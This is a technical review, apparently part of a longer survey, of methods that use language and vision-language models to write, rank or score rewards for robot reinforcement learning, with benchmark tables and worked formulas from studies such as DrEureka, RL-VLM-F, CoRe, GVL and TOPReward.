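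DrEureka adds an instruction for GPT-4 to include terms for safe, smooth movement in the reward. It also adds *domain randomisation*, which varies the simulator's physics during training so that the policy learns to cope with differences. To find suitable ranges, DrEureka changes one property at a time, such as friction, and records the values at which an initial policy still works. GPT-4 then produces 16 configurations that specify which properties to vary and by how much within those limits, and the algorithm trains policies on each.

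The researchers asked for a speed of 2 metres per second and measured the robot on a five-metre track:

| Reward and physics settings | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Both designed by people | 1.32 |
| Original Eureka | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomisation | 1.21 |
| DrEureka's reward, ranges chosen by people | 1.35 |
| DrEureka's reward and ranges, average of 16 | 1.66 |
| DrEureka's reward and ranges, best of 16 | 1.83 |

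DrEureka's reward did about as well as the human-designed one when people chose the ranges for the physics parameters, so most of the improvement seems to come from GPT-4's choice of ranges. When GPT-4 chose them without the earlier tests, 15 of the 16 policies moved dangerously or triggered the motors' safety cut-off.

The second test was to rotate a cube in a robot hand for 20 seconds. The policy received only the finger joint angles, not the cube's position. The best of the 16 policies turned the cube 9.39 radians, or about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. The 16 policies averaged 4.67 radians, but they dropped the cube after 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy never dropped it. Picking the best policy required trying all of them on the physical hand, because DrEureka cannot predict which will transfer.

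DrEureka also trained the four-legged robot to walk on a yoga ball, a task for which no human-designed reward existed, though people still had to build a simulation of it. In the laboratory, the robot stayed on the ball for 15 seconds on average while a person held it on a loose strap. The simulator couldn't properly model the soft, bouncy ball, so this is fairly strong evidence that the policy could tolerate errors in the simulated physics.

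### What newer systems add

In *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning*, Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to adjust the weights of reward terms during training. They split an existing human-written reward into its terms and trained a network to predict the return from each one separately. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a set of formulas for weighting the terms, such as making each weight proportional to the term's average return. It also added one reward term. Every 100 rounds of training, GPT-4o was given the policy's results on each term and chose one of the formulas.

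On six simulated robots, this raised the total reward by an average of 6.48% over a fixed sum of the terms. When GPT-4o set the weights itself instead of choosing a formula, the total reward was lower on all six, and on three it was lower than with the fixed sum. This is the most direct evidence that a language model can be useful for managing a reward but poor at setting its numbers. However, the researchers measured reward rather than task success and did no physical tests.

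Most other recent work improves the search. RF-Agent organises the candidate programs as a tree, and *R^2E* (2026) gives the model different roles instead of generating every candidate the same way. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* raises doubts about how much such refinements contribute. It tested 30 design choices, some from existing methods and some new, and only four clearly helped. These included summarising the training feedback and keeping the policy version that earned the most reward during training. An existing method with a few simple choices added outperformed all six published methods in the comparison.

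Newer systems still have to train policies to find out which rewards work. In one batch, all eight reward programs for pressing a button passed the code check, but the policies trained on them had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Later rounds brought diminishing returns, probably because they mostly adjusted coefficients and rarely changed the programs' structure.

Li, Tan and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Scripted Search*, put the training time at several hours for a single evaluation and hundreds of hours for a full search. In one tree-based search method, tested on seven two-handed tasks, 77% of the 684 candidate rewards neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Li, Tan and Wang's system keeps every result and lets a language model agent decide which ones to examine before it writes the next batch. The agent can't run evaluations or change their records.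 With the same number of evaluations, the system's success rate on ten tasks was 29.9% higher than the average of earlier methods.

A stronger model might need fewer attempts. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a version of Eureka with GPT-6 Astra as a baseline and limits it to two rounds of two candidates to match the training budget of the other methods. The small search therefore doesn't show that four candidates are enough.

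A better search also doesn't correct a flawed task score. In tests reported in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, nine of 67 policies for simulated humanoids earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but human raters judged the movements of all nine unnatural. A simple script that made the humanoid hop while facing backwards earned a comparable score for walking. In another simulation, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

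## Letting a model rank the robot's attempts

A language model that picks poor numbers for a reward function may still recognize which of two attempts went better. If one rollout left the drawer 40 millimetres open and another left it 5 millimetres open, the model only has to judge which result is closer to "open the drawer", not whether 40 millimetres should get a reward of 0.6 or 0.8. Several methods fit a reward function to many such comparisons, as researchers had already done with people's preferences.

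### Why comparing is easier than scoring

Zeng and Xu (2023), in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*, asked for rankings because language models handle exact numbers poorly. Scores also need a scale that stays the same across queries. If a model gives a half-open drawer 0.5 in one query and 0.3 in the next, a reward trained on those scores can easily rank a slightly better attempt below a worse one. Comparisons don't need a consistent scale across queries because both attempts appear in the same query.

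*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested whether it is better to have a vision-language model compare two camera images or score a single image from 0 to 1. Both methods used the same number of queries, and each trained a reward network on the model's answers. Comparisons led to better policies on all seven simulated tasks. For opening a drawer, the network trained on scores gave 0 to every image, probably because most of the model's scores were 0. This recreates the sparse reward problem, which comparisons can reduce because they can still rank two failed attempts.

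Each comparison carries very little information, so *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) argues for absolute ratings, such as bad, average or good. It reports that its method, ERL-VLM, makes better use of the model's feedback than comparisons do. Ni, Lu and Cai (2026), in *CoRe*, found the opposite when they gave each method about 5,000 labels per task. Over seven tasks, the average success rate was 57% with RL-VLM-F's comparisons and 37% with ERL-VLM's ratings. Results varied widely by task, with ratings doing better at pressing a button (33% against 0%) and comparisons doing far better at turning a dial (72% against 3%). Ni and colleagues were promoting their own comparison method, so the question still seems open.

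### From comparisons to a reward

The standard way to turn comparisons into a reward is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a judge prefers rollout $\tau_1$ to rollout $\tau_2$:

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)}}{e^{\beta R(\tau_1)} + e^{\beta R(\tau_2)}}$$

Here $R$ is the return of a rollout, and $\beta$ sets how reliably the judge picks the rollout with the higher return. At $\beta = 0$ the judge is tossing a coin. Zeng and colleagues set it to 0.9. If the two returns are 2 and 1, the formula gives

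$$P = \frac{e^{1.8}}{e^{1.8} + e^{0.9}} = \frac{6.05}{6.05 + 2.46} \approx 0.71$$

The returns are unknown during training, so the algorithm adjusts the reward function to make the judge's known answers as probable as possible, usually by minimising $-\log P$ over all the comparisons. In this example, the loss is 0.34 if the judge preferred the rollout with a return of 2 and 1.24 if the judge preferred the other one. The gradient of the loss with respect to the returns is also about two and a half times as large for the second answer, so surprising answers change the reward most.

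Only the difference between the returns matters, so returns of 102 and 101 also give 0.71, whereas returns of 4 and 2 give 0.86. If the judge's rankings are always consistent, training can keep improving the fit indefinitely by scaling up every reward. Practical systems therefore limit the reward's range. The networks in RL-VLM-F, for example, can only output values between −1 and 1.

The formula also assumes that the judge errs mainly when two rollouts are close in quality. Zeng and Xu saw a language model make some of these mistakes when comparing numbers that differed by about 0.001. But a model that misinterprets the task, for example by taking a larger number to mean a more closed drawer, can be wrong about every pair, and more comparisons then only reinforce the wrong reward.

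Rank2Reward applied the same formula to the order of video frames, and Robometer also learns partly from preferences. Both use a neural network to compute the reward, but the formula works equally well with a reward program that has adjustable numbers.

### Adjusting the numbers in a program

Zeng and Xu used it this way on three simulated skills: touching an object, lifting one, and pushing one to a target. Zeng and colleagues later developed the method further and tested it on nine tasks. They call it *self-alignment* because one language model both writes the reward program and judges the results.

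The model writes the program in four steps:

1. It describes the skill in words, given the robot's possible movements and sensor readings.
2. It chooses the readings that matter and explains why. For touching an object, it keeps the positions of the joints and the object but drops the joint velocities.
3. It lists what the robot should and shouldn't do. The second list can set penalties of different sizes for different mistakes.
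4. It turns all this into a Python function that returns a reward.

The structure of the program then stays the same, and two nested loops adjust its numbers. The inner loop trains a policy on the current reward and stores the rollouts. The outer loop takes some rollouts from the newest policy and some older ones, and ranks them twice, once by their return and once by asking the language model. The model first groups rollouts with similar results. Only pairs from different groups count, which avoids many of the close comparisons that the model gets wrong.

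Next, the algorithm collects every pair on which the two rankings disagree. It adds an equal number of pairs on which they agree, so that correcting the mistakes doesn't spoil what the reward already gets right. If $\theta$ stands for the numbers in the program and $D$ for the collected pairs, with the model's preferred rollout first, the probability of $\theta$ given the rankings is

$$p(\theta \mid D) \propto p(\theta) \prod_{(\tau_i, \tau_j) \in D} P_\theta(\tau_i \succ \tau_j)$$

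Calculating this exactly for every possible $\theta$ is impractical, so the algorithm uses the Metropolis-Hastings method. It changes $\theta$ at random and checks how well the new reward fits the rankings. The standard method sometimes accepts a worse value to explore, but Zeng and Xu describe accepting only changes that reduce the inconsistency, which makes their version closer to a random search for the best fit.

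The drawer robot that kept holding the handle earns 0.1 per decision for contact and a bonus of 1 for opening the drawer. Rollout A holds the handle for 70 decisions and returns 7. Rollout B touches it for 20, opens the drawer and returns 3. The language model prefers B, but with $\beta$ at 0.9, the current reward assigns that preference a probability of less than 3%. An update that raises the bonus from 1 to 6 increases B's return to 8 and the probability to 71%.

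Cutting the reward for contact to 0.01 would also put B ahead. One comparison isn't enough to choose between these changes, which may lead to different behaviour in training.

Sometimes the two rankings agree and the policy still fails. For example, every rollout might end with the gripper near the handle and the drawer shut. Both rankings then put the rollout with the closest gripper first, so there is no disagreement to learn from. The language model then receives a description of what happened and identifies the reward term that is limiting the robot's progress. It indicates only whether to raise or lower the number, because it tends to get such exact values wrong.

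Zeng and colleagues show on their project page how this worked for PickCube, in which a robot arm lifts a cube to a goal position. At one point the robot had learned to pick up the cube but rushed towards the goal, and the cube slipped out and the robot had to grasp it again. By the 35th iteration, the weights for reaching the goal and staying there had risen further, while the other numbers stayed fixed. The robot now brought the cube close to the goal but not exactly to it. The two weights settled a few iterations later.

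### Results on nine simulated tasks

To measure how much the updates helped, Zeng and colleagues also trained policies on the language model's first program without updating its numbers. These policies almost never succeeded on PickCube or on PegInsertion, in which the robot puts a peg into a hole. The model could choose sensible terms for these tasks, but the terms were of little use until the numbers were right.

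Pushing a chair went differently:

| Reward for PushChair | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Written by experts | 35.34% |
| Language model's program, numbers fixed | 60.59% |
| Language model's program, numbers updated | 83.65% |

The first draft of the reward beat the experts' reward by 25 percentage points, and the updates added another 23. However, a table in the paper puts the first draft, kept fixed, at 69%, which would shrink the second gain to about 15 points. So on this task the updates improved a reward that already worked, while on some others they turned failure into success.

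Zeng and colleagues also compare self-alignment with Eureka. In three comparisons, Eureka used about 4, 73 and 10 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that language model providers charge for. They describe the saving as "up to 100 times", which is generous because the largest ratio is 73 and the median is 10.

The success rates in this comparison are harder to interpret because Eureka's policies trained for only five epochs, or passes of training, before the language model received feedback on them. A good reward may look useless that early. The original Eureka based its feedback on much longer training runs, so a weak result here is little evidence of how well Eureka performs with the computing time it was designed for.

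Token ratios may also be the wrong way to compare the methods' costs, because they leave out policy training. Ni and colleagues ran a small Eureka search with a cheap model in 2026, which used about 30,000 tokens per task and cost three cents. Training the policies is usually the expensive part, and self-alignment could save more there because it keeps adjusting one reward instead of training a policy on every new reward program.

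### How absent the humans were

This method doesn't need people to demonstrate the task or compare rollouts, but someone still has to write a success test for each task. People also chose and named the readings that the language model can use.

The simulator's success test has a small role, but it is important because the same language model writes the reward program and ranks the attempts, so both can contain the same mistake. If the model misreads which direction counts as open, the program may reward closing the drawer, and the model may also rank attempts that close it higher. The rewards and the ranking would then agree, and only the success test would reveal the error.

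The language model also judges only the last state of each rollout. If the final readings match, a robot that eases the drawer open ranks the same as one that yanks it open and knocks over a glass on the way. The reward is summed over the whole rollout, so the comparisons constrain the total but show little about which moments should get credit.

All nine tasks were in simulation. On a physical robot, the method would need another way to get the readings and to find out whether the policy succeeded.

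### Comparing camera images

RL-VLM-F learns a reward without those readings. A vision-language model compares two camera images and picks the one closer to the goal. This allows rewards for folding cloth or straightening a rope, materials whose shapes are hard to describe in numbers.

After every 4,000 steps of the drawer task, the system picks 40 random pairs of images from the robot's practice. For each pair, it first prompts the model to describe each image and any difference that matters for the goal. It then gives the model that description and prompts it to choose one image or mark the pair as undecided. The system discards the undecided pairs and trains the reward network on the rest. It then recalculates the reward for all the stored experience, since the old rewards came from a less trained network. Only the goal phrase in the prompts, such as "to open the drawer", changes from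 task to task.

Wang and colleagues used Gemini Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for folding cloth, which Gemini Pro judged poorly. They allowed up to 20,000 comparisons for the drawer task but only 500 for the cloth task, because GPT-4V had a usage limit. As an upper bound, they also trained rewards on comparisons decided by each benchmark's own reward function. Policies trained using the vision-language models' comparisons did about as well as those policies or better on every task except folding cloth.

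On one task, sweeping a cube into a hole, the vision-language model's comparisons worked better than the benchmark's handwritten reward. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because that reward includes a term for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do.

The model answered more accurately when the images differed more, and on every task it was right more often than wrong. The learned rewards still rose and fell many times during an expert's rollout, although on two of the three tasks examined they were highest when the task was furthest along. Difficulty comparing similar images may also explain why training on corrections chosen by a vision-language model barely helped in *Learning from Failure*.

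Some of the set-up favoured RL-VLM-F. On the drawer and the two other tasks with a robot arm, the researchers made the arm invisible in the images so that the model would concentrate on the object. They also centred the camera on the object and started the gripper close to it. An invisible arm can't block the camera's view, which removes one of the easiest ways to fool a reward based on images. But the image doesn't change until the gripper moves the object, so the reward can't guide the arm to the object. Starting the gripper close makes up for this.

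Wang and colleagues suggest that software could edit the arm out of images from a physical robot. The policy would also take extra work to transfer, because it learned from the simulator's exact positions and only the reward network used images.

### Tasks without an overall order

RL-VLM-F gives every image a single score, which doesn't work for some tasks. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must keep moving clockwise around a ring. Each position would need a higher score than the one before it, so after a full lap the first position would need a higher score than itself.

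Their system therefore learns two rewards from the same comparisons. The absolute reward scores one image, as in RL-VLM-F. The relative reward comes from a network that takes two images and estimates the probability that the first is closer to the goal. During practice, it compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier. Let $p^+$ be the estimated probability that the current image is better, and $p^-$ the estimate that the earlier one is better when the network receives the images in the opposite order. The relative reward is

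$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p^+ > 0.52 \text{ and } p^- < 0.48 \\ -1 & \text{if } p^- > 0.52 \text{ and } p^+ < 0.48 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A threshold of 0.52 is barely above chance, but asking about the images in both orders removes many answers that depend on which image came first. Without this check, performance fell noticeably. The system then puts the absolute and relative rewards on the same scale and averages them to get the final reward.

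The relative reward worked on the ring, where the absolute one failed, but it can also reward going round in circles on tasks where that isn't wanted. As *ViStep-RL* proved, a reward that adds up to zero around every loop has to be the difference between two values of a single function, and the relative reward isn't. In principle, a robot could open a drawer quickly, collecting rewards of 1, and then close it so slowly that the network detects no change over 16 steps and outputs 0. The absolute half of the reward reduces the gain from doing this but doesn't rule it out.

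VLM-AR3L and RL-VLM-F both succeeded every time on all six control and manipulation tasks, although Chen and colleagues report that their method, VLM-AR3L, consistently outperforms earlier ones. The gains were in the video game Minecraft, where success rose from 50% to 95% at milking a cow and from 47% to 70% at shearing a sheep.

Those perfect scores are for the best version of each policy saved during training. Ni and colleagues instead report final success, and in their tests RL-VLM-F reached 80% when pushing a football into a goal and 58% when sweeping the cube, two of the tasks on which it scored 100% here. The two papers also used different training settings, which may explain part of the gap. But picking the best saved version requires a separate measure of success, which a robot with only a learned reward wouldn't have.

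Chen and colleagues also measured how often different models compared images correctly, using 100 pairs for each task. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Model | Opening a drawer | Range over ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 70–91% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 65% | 60–81% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67% | 50–76% |
| CLIP | 7% | 7–67% |

CLIP's 7% accuracy on the drawer task was far worse than chance, and the opposite of its answers would have been right 93% of the time. A reward based on CLIP would probably have taught the robot to keep the drawer shut, and nothing in CLIP's output would have revealed the error.

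A learned reward can still be better than the individual answers it was trained on. Chen and colleagues got worse policies when they queried a vision-language model directly during practice than when they trained a reward network on its comparisons. Training on many comparisons smooths out some of the noise, and it took about a twentieth as many queries.

### Combining code with comparisons

A reward program can give precise credit for moving a gripper to a handle but works poorly with cloth. A reward network trained on images works better with cloth but needs many comparisons to learn a task with several stages. CoRe adds the two rewards together, limiting each to between −0.5 and 0.5 so that neither dominates the total.

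The program comes from a search like Eureka's, with four candidates in each of five rounds. During training, CoRe chooses between candidates by checking how often each gives the higher return to the clip that a vision-language model preferred. If one candidate agrees with 400 of 500 comparisons and another with 350, CoRe keeps the first. This should be much quicker than training a policy on each candidate, although the paper measured 2.15 hours for a full CoRe run and 1.87 hours for its small Eureka search.

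This choice also guards against a flawed success measure. In one task, a robot has to hammer in a nail. A search that measured only how far the nail moved could favour a reward that led the robot to hit it with the hammer's handle. A judge with the whole hammer in view can rank such an attempt lower.

For the reward network, the vision-language model compares two short video clips instead of two images. Its input is three frames from each clip, along with pictures of the task at the start and at the end. With clips, 51.5% of its answers were correct, 15.0% were wrong and 33.5% gave no preference. With single images, the figures were 41.6%, 15.6% and 42.8%. Clips helped mostly because the model gave a preference more often. When it did, it was right about 77% of the time with clips and 73% with images.

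The model also gives each frame a progress score. These scores are noisy, with a rank correlation of only 0.48 with real progress, so CoRe doesn't use them as the reward. It uses them as a hint about which frames in a clip deserve the credit, while the comparisons remain the main training signal. The table below gives average success on seven simulated tasks with rigid objects, such as drawers, buttons and pegs:

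| Reward | Average success |
|---|---|
| First program alone | 53% |
| Program alone after the last revision | 83% |
| Reward network alone, without the frame scores | 42% |
| Reward network alone, with the frame scores | 59% |
| Program and reward network together | 99% |
| Dense reward supplied with the benchmark | 99% |

The hint from the frame scores made a difference of 17 percentage points, so scores can help even when they are too noisy to use as rewards. On the three tasks with cloth, rope and water, the reward network alone always beat the program alone, and the combination did best.

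CoRe needed 500 comparisons for each rigid-object task, while RL-VLM-F needed 5,000 in the same tests. Using stronger models helped less than combining the program with the reward network. On the hammer task, replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-5.4 raised the program's success rate from 54.0% to 54.7% at nine times the cost. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with Gemini 3 Flash raised the reward network's success rate from 49.3% to 62.6%, but CoRe reached 97% with the two cheaper models.

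CoRe still needs some human input, although Ni and colleagues describe it as working "without human involvement". It chooses its first program by task completion in the simulator, as Eureka does, so it needs a success measure. Somebody also has to supply a picture of the finished task and explain the simulator's numbers to the language model, for example by listing which points on the cloth are its corners. The arm was invisible in these images too.

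Unlike the other comparison methods here, CoRe also went through tests on a physical arm. The researchers rebuilt the real scenes in simulation, trained the policies there, and ran each one 20 times on the arm without further training:

| Physical task | Eureka | RL-VLM-F | CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 70% | 65% | 90% |
| Turn a dial | 45% | 45% | 70% |
| Hammer a nail | 0% | 35% | 80% |

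On a physical robot, CoRe's policies scored only 5 to 10 percentage points lower than in simulation, which is good evidence that they transfer. But the learned reward wasn't used in these trials, and the policies got the objects' positions from printed markers. The trials didn't test whether a vision-language model can rank a physical robot's attempts with the arm in view and no simulator to hide it.

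## Asking an unmodified vision-language model for a score

The comparison methods in the previous section train a reward network on a model's answers. A more direct approach uses the model's output as the reward and trains only the policy. Researchers call this *zero-shot* scoring because the model has not been trained on the task. Defining the reward for a new skill then takes little more than a sentence describing the skill.

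A score of 0.8 may not mean that the task is 80% complete, or that 80% of rollouts with that score succeeded. None of the three methods below directly produces a score that is *calibrated* in either sense.

### Matching an image to a sentence

CLIP consists of two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training on captioned pictures made the vectors of a picture and its caption point in similar directions. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this similarity as a reward for simulated robots. If $s$ is the vector of the camera image and $g$ is the vector of a sentence describing the goal, the reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

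$$R = \frac{g \cdot s}{\lVert g \rVert\, \lVert s \rVert}$$

The cosine depends on everything in the image, including lighting and background. To reduce this, the researchers added a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a humanoid robot" alongside "a humanoid robot kneeling". Let $b$ be the vector of this baseline sentence, and scale all three vectors to length 1. The corrected reward is

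$$R = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \alpha\, \mathrm{proj}_L(s) + (1-\alpha)\, s - g \right\rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{proj}_L(s)$ is the point closest to $s$ on the line through $b$ and $g$. With $\alpha$ at 0, this is the plain cosine. With $\alpha$ at 1, only the position along the line counts.

In a made-up example with three-number vectors, let $g$ be (0.6, 0.8, 0) and $b$ be (−0.6, 0.8, 0), so that only the first number relates to kneeling. As the robot starts to bend its knees, a shadow also moves, and the image vector changes from (0, 0.8, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.5, 0.81). The plain cosine falls from 0.64 to 0.58 despite the progress. With $\alpha$ at 1, the reward rises from 0.82 to 0.955. But the line can also leave out things that matter, and intermediate values of $\alpha$ usually worked best.

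The main test used the plain cosine to teach a simulated humanoid eight poses. One of the researchers watched 100 rollouts per pose and counted a rollout as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it:

| Pose | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Kneeling, lotus position, standing up, arms raised, splits | 100% each |
| Hands on hips | 64% |
| Arms crossed, standing on one leg | 0% each |

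Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and the difference may be too subtle for CLIP to detect. Standing on one leg may be impossible for this humanoid because it has round feet. The baseline sentence didn't help with any of these three poses.

The robot learned to kneel only when its rewards came from the largest of four CLIP models. It succeeded every time with that model and never with the other three, even though the match between the models' rewards and human labels improved steadily with size. Success also depended on how the simulation looked. The kneeling policy succeeded in 36% of rollouts with the simulator's original colours and camera, 91% with more realistic colours, and 100% once the camera angle was improved too.

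Reinforcement learning can use the cosine as a reward even though a value of 0.3 doesn't mean that the robot is 30% of the way to kneeling. The units of a reward don't matter when every rollout has the same length. Rocamonde and colleagues had to enforce that condition in CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart. Rollouts there normally end when the pole falls, so *any* positive reward teaches balancing, because longer rollouts collect more of it.

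Rewarding the cosine similarity itself makes sense when the robot should hold a pose. For a drawer task, a designer could instead reward the change in similarity, so that the robot earns nothing by waiting. This wouldn't help if the similarity changes in the wrong direction, as CLIP's did in the earlier drawer comparisons.

### Scoring shuffled frames

Larger vision-language models can answer questions, so one can ask them what percentage of a task is complete. Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024) tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro in *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*. The answers were too inconsistent to use when they asked about one frame at a time. When they supplied the whole video in order, the percentages rose steadily whether or not the robot was making progress, because the model could produce a plausible answer from the frame order alone.

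Their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), removes that shortcut by shuffling the frames:

1. The program takes 30 frames from the video.
2. The model receives the first frame, labelled 0%, and the task description.
3. It then receives the frames in random order, describes each one and gives it a percentage.
4. The program puts the percentages back in chronological order.

The labelled first frame is necessary because many videos make sense played forwards or backwards. Without it, shuffled frames of a drawer opening could just as well show one closing.

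To test the scores without measuring real progress, the researchers used *value-order correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between the scores and the frames' order in time. For $n$ frames with no tied scores,

$$\text{VOC} = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a frame's place in the video and its place when the frames are sorted by score. Five frames with scores of 0, 30, 20, 60 and 100 have one neighbouring pair in the wrong order, which gives a VOC of 0.9. Scores of 0, 3, 2, 4 and 5 give 0.9 as well. VOC therefore can't show whether a score of 60% means that 60% of the task is done.

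VOC is also suitable only when progress never goes backwards. Wang and colleagues, who marked mistakes in robot recordings, point out that VOC can penalise a model for correctly lowering its score during a mistake. In the earlier video, where the gripper slips and the drawer rolls back, a perfect measurement of the drawer's opening has a VOC of about 0.84, while a program that just counts frames scores 1.

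On a sample of expert robot demonstrations from the RT-1 dataset, GVL's average VOC was 0.74, compared with −0.08 for single frames. On 250 harder tasks with two-armed robots, its median VOC was only 0.12. Adding one scored demonstration of the task to the prompt raised the median to 0.37. Videos of people doing the task also helped, but both kinds of example bring back some human work.

A low VOC can result from a bad video or a bad answer from the model. RoboNet, a dataset of largely random robot movements, averaged a VOC of −0.85 with Gemini and 0.24 with GPT-4o. Refusals and badly formatted answers seem to count as −1 in these results, which may explain much of the gap.

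GVL can also detect failures, because a model has trouble putting the shuffled frames of a confused attempt back in order. In simulation, counting a rollout as a success if its VOC was above 0.5 was right 71% of the time, compared with 62% for asking the model directly. When the frames weren't shuffled, successes and failures had nearly the same VOCs.

To use the scores in training, Ma and colleagues took the difference in score between neighbouring frames. In imitation learning, they weighted an action that raised the score from $v_k$ to $v_{k+1}$ by $e^{\tau(v_{k+1}-v_k)}$, where $\tau$ sets how strongly the difference counts. Across seven tasks with physical robots, this weighting improved results on four, made no difference on one and worsened results on two. In one of those two, opening a drawer, success fell from 6 out of 10 to 4 out of 10. The overhead camera didn't show the drawer's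 progress clearly, and VOC on that task was 0.09.

*OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios et al., 2025) repeated the method with more models. Models with publicly available weights reached only about 60–70% of the VOC of the best proprietary ones, and the smallest scored close to zero. On electronics assembly that required sub-millimetre precision, zero-shot scores were no better than chance. Budzianowski and colleagues recommend GVL mainly for cleaning up datasets. In one collection of 150 recordings, the scores identified the only one that had gone differently from the rest. Scoring errors matter less in this use than in a reward, since a person can check a flagged recording before deleting it.

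### Reading the probability of "True"

Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the weaker models understood the videos but were bad at writing numbers. Their method doesn't ask for any. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether the statement is true. Before a language model produces a word, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and TOPReward reads the probability of "True":

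$$r_t = \log p(\text{"True"} \mid \text{frames } 1 \text{ to } t,\ \text{instruction})$$

Repeating the query with longer and longer portions of the video gives a progress curve. A rescaled version runs from 0 to 1 within each rollout:

$$s_t = \frac{r_t - \min_j r_j}{\max_j r_j - \min_j r_j}$$

The rescaling discards how high the probability of "True" gets. Suppose it rises from 0.1% to 1%, 10% and 50% during a successful rollout. The rescaled scores are 0, 0.37, 0.74 and 1. In a failed rollout, the probability might rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%, 0.3% and 0.4%, but the rescaled scores would be 0, 0.50, 0.79 and 1, slightly better than those of the success. The formula also needs the rollout's highest and lowest values, so it can't provide a reward while the robot is working. Chen and colleagues use it only for plots and for measuring VOC.

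The raw score avoids both problems but isn't a calibrated probability of success. On 150 successful rollouts with the correct instruction, it averaged −1.68, which corresponds to a probability of about 19%.

The researchers built a benchmark, ManiRewardBench, with 130 real tasks on four types of robot. People marked when each subtask began and ended. On the 113 tasks used to measure progress, TOPReward with the open model Qwen3-VL-8B had a VOC of 0.94, compared with 0.32 for GVL with the same model. The two methods also went through a test on 33 existing robot datasets:

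| Model | VOC with GVL | VOC with TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | 0.43 |

GVL scored higher than TOPReward with Gemini, possibly because Google's interface wraps every prompt in a chat format. Adding a similar format to Qwen3-VL-8B's prompt cut TOPReward's VOC from 0.95 to 0.50 on three of the benchmark's robots. A newer model doesn't necessarily help. *ARS* (2026) tried TOPReward with Qwen3.6-27B and several prompt formats, and reports a VOC of only 0.45.

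These comparisons favor TOPReward in one respect, because GVL has to work out the order of the frames, whereas TOPReward receives them in order. A score that merely rose with the length of the video would have a perfect VOC. The researchers therefore also paired the 150 successful videos with instructions for other tasks. The average score fell from −1.68 to −5.04, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%, so the score does depend on the instruction.

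To detect success, the method combines the rise in the score over a rollout with the answer to a separate yes-or-no question about the full video. With Qwen3-VL-8B, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time, compared with 73% for GVL using the same model. The combined score is also relative, because the method standardises each part over the whole set of rollouts.

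On a physical arm, they used differences between raw scores to weight 50 demonstrations for each of six tasks:

$$w_t = \min\left(e^{0.2\,(r_t - r_{t-1})},\ 2\right)$$

If the probability of "True" rises tenfold between two queries, the actions in between get a weight of 1.58. If it falls tenfold, they get 0.63. The weighted version did better than plain imitation on all six tasks, raising the average from 4.8 to 6.8 out of 10, counting partial successes. With ten trials per task, the individual gains are uncertain, but it is encouraging that all six tasks improved. As with GVL, the robot learned from human demonstrations, so neither experiment tested what happens when a policy searches for actions that raise the score.

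### Time and cost per query

A CLIP query takes little compute because the system computes the sentence's vector once and then needs only one pass through the network for each image. The humanoid still practised for 10 million steps, or 100,000 rollouts of 100 steps each, which is far more than most physical robots could attempt. Training used four graphics processors to draw the images and score them in batches of 3,200.

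GVL is slower because the model writes a description and a percentage for each of the 30 frames, and in these tests it did so only after the video had finished. TOPReward doesn't need the model to write an answer, but it runs the model again for every point on the progress curve.

The 27-billion-parameter model in *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reads ten frames, plus final images from any other cameras, and gives a probability of success in a median of 0.26 seconds on one H100 processor. This costs about $0.19 per 1,000 answers, excluding video processing. The model has had extra training on robot videos, but this shouldn't change its speed.

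At that rate, judging each of the 5,040 rollouts in the drawer study once would take 22 minutes and cost about a dollar, whereas a person would need 14 hours. Scoring all 75 decisions in every rollout would take 27 hours and cost $73. Dense rewards are therefore affordable, but computing them on a single processor would probably delay training.

### How models of late 2026 do as judges

Most published tests of GVL and TOPReward used models from 2025. More recent studies usually test an easier task, judging whether the robot succeeded. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of a model's accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures, so guessing scores 50%.

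*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, reached 77%. Models did well when they could see whether an object had moved, but none exceeded 60% on assembly tasks that depended on contact between parts. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to answer "success", and more reasoning didn't reduce this bias. Cropping the video to the relevant area raised the best model's score by about 2 percentage points.

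Chen tested newer models, giving each one four frames per attempt:

| Model | One type of arm (268 attempts) | Eight other robot settings (459 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |
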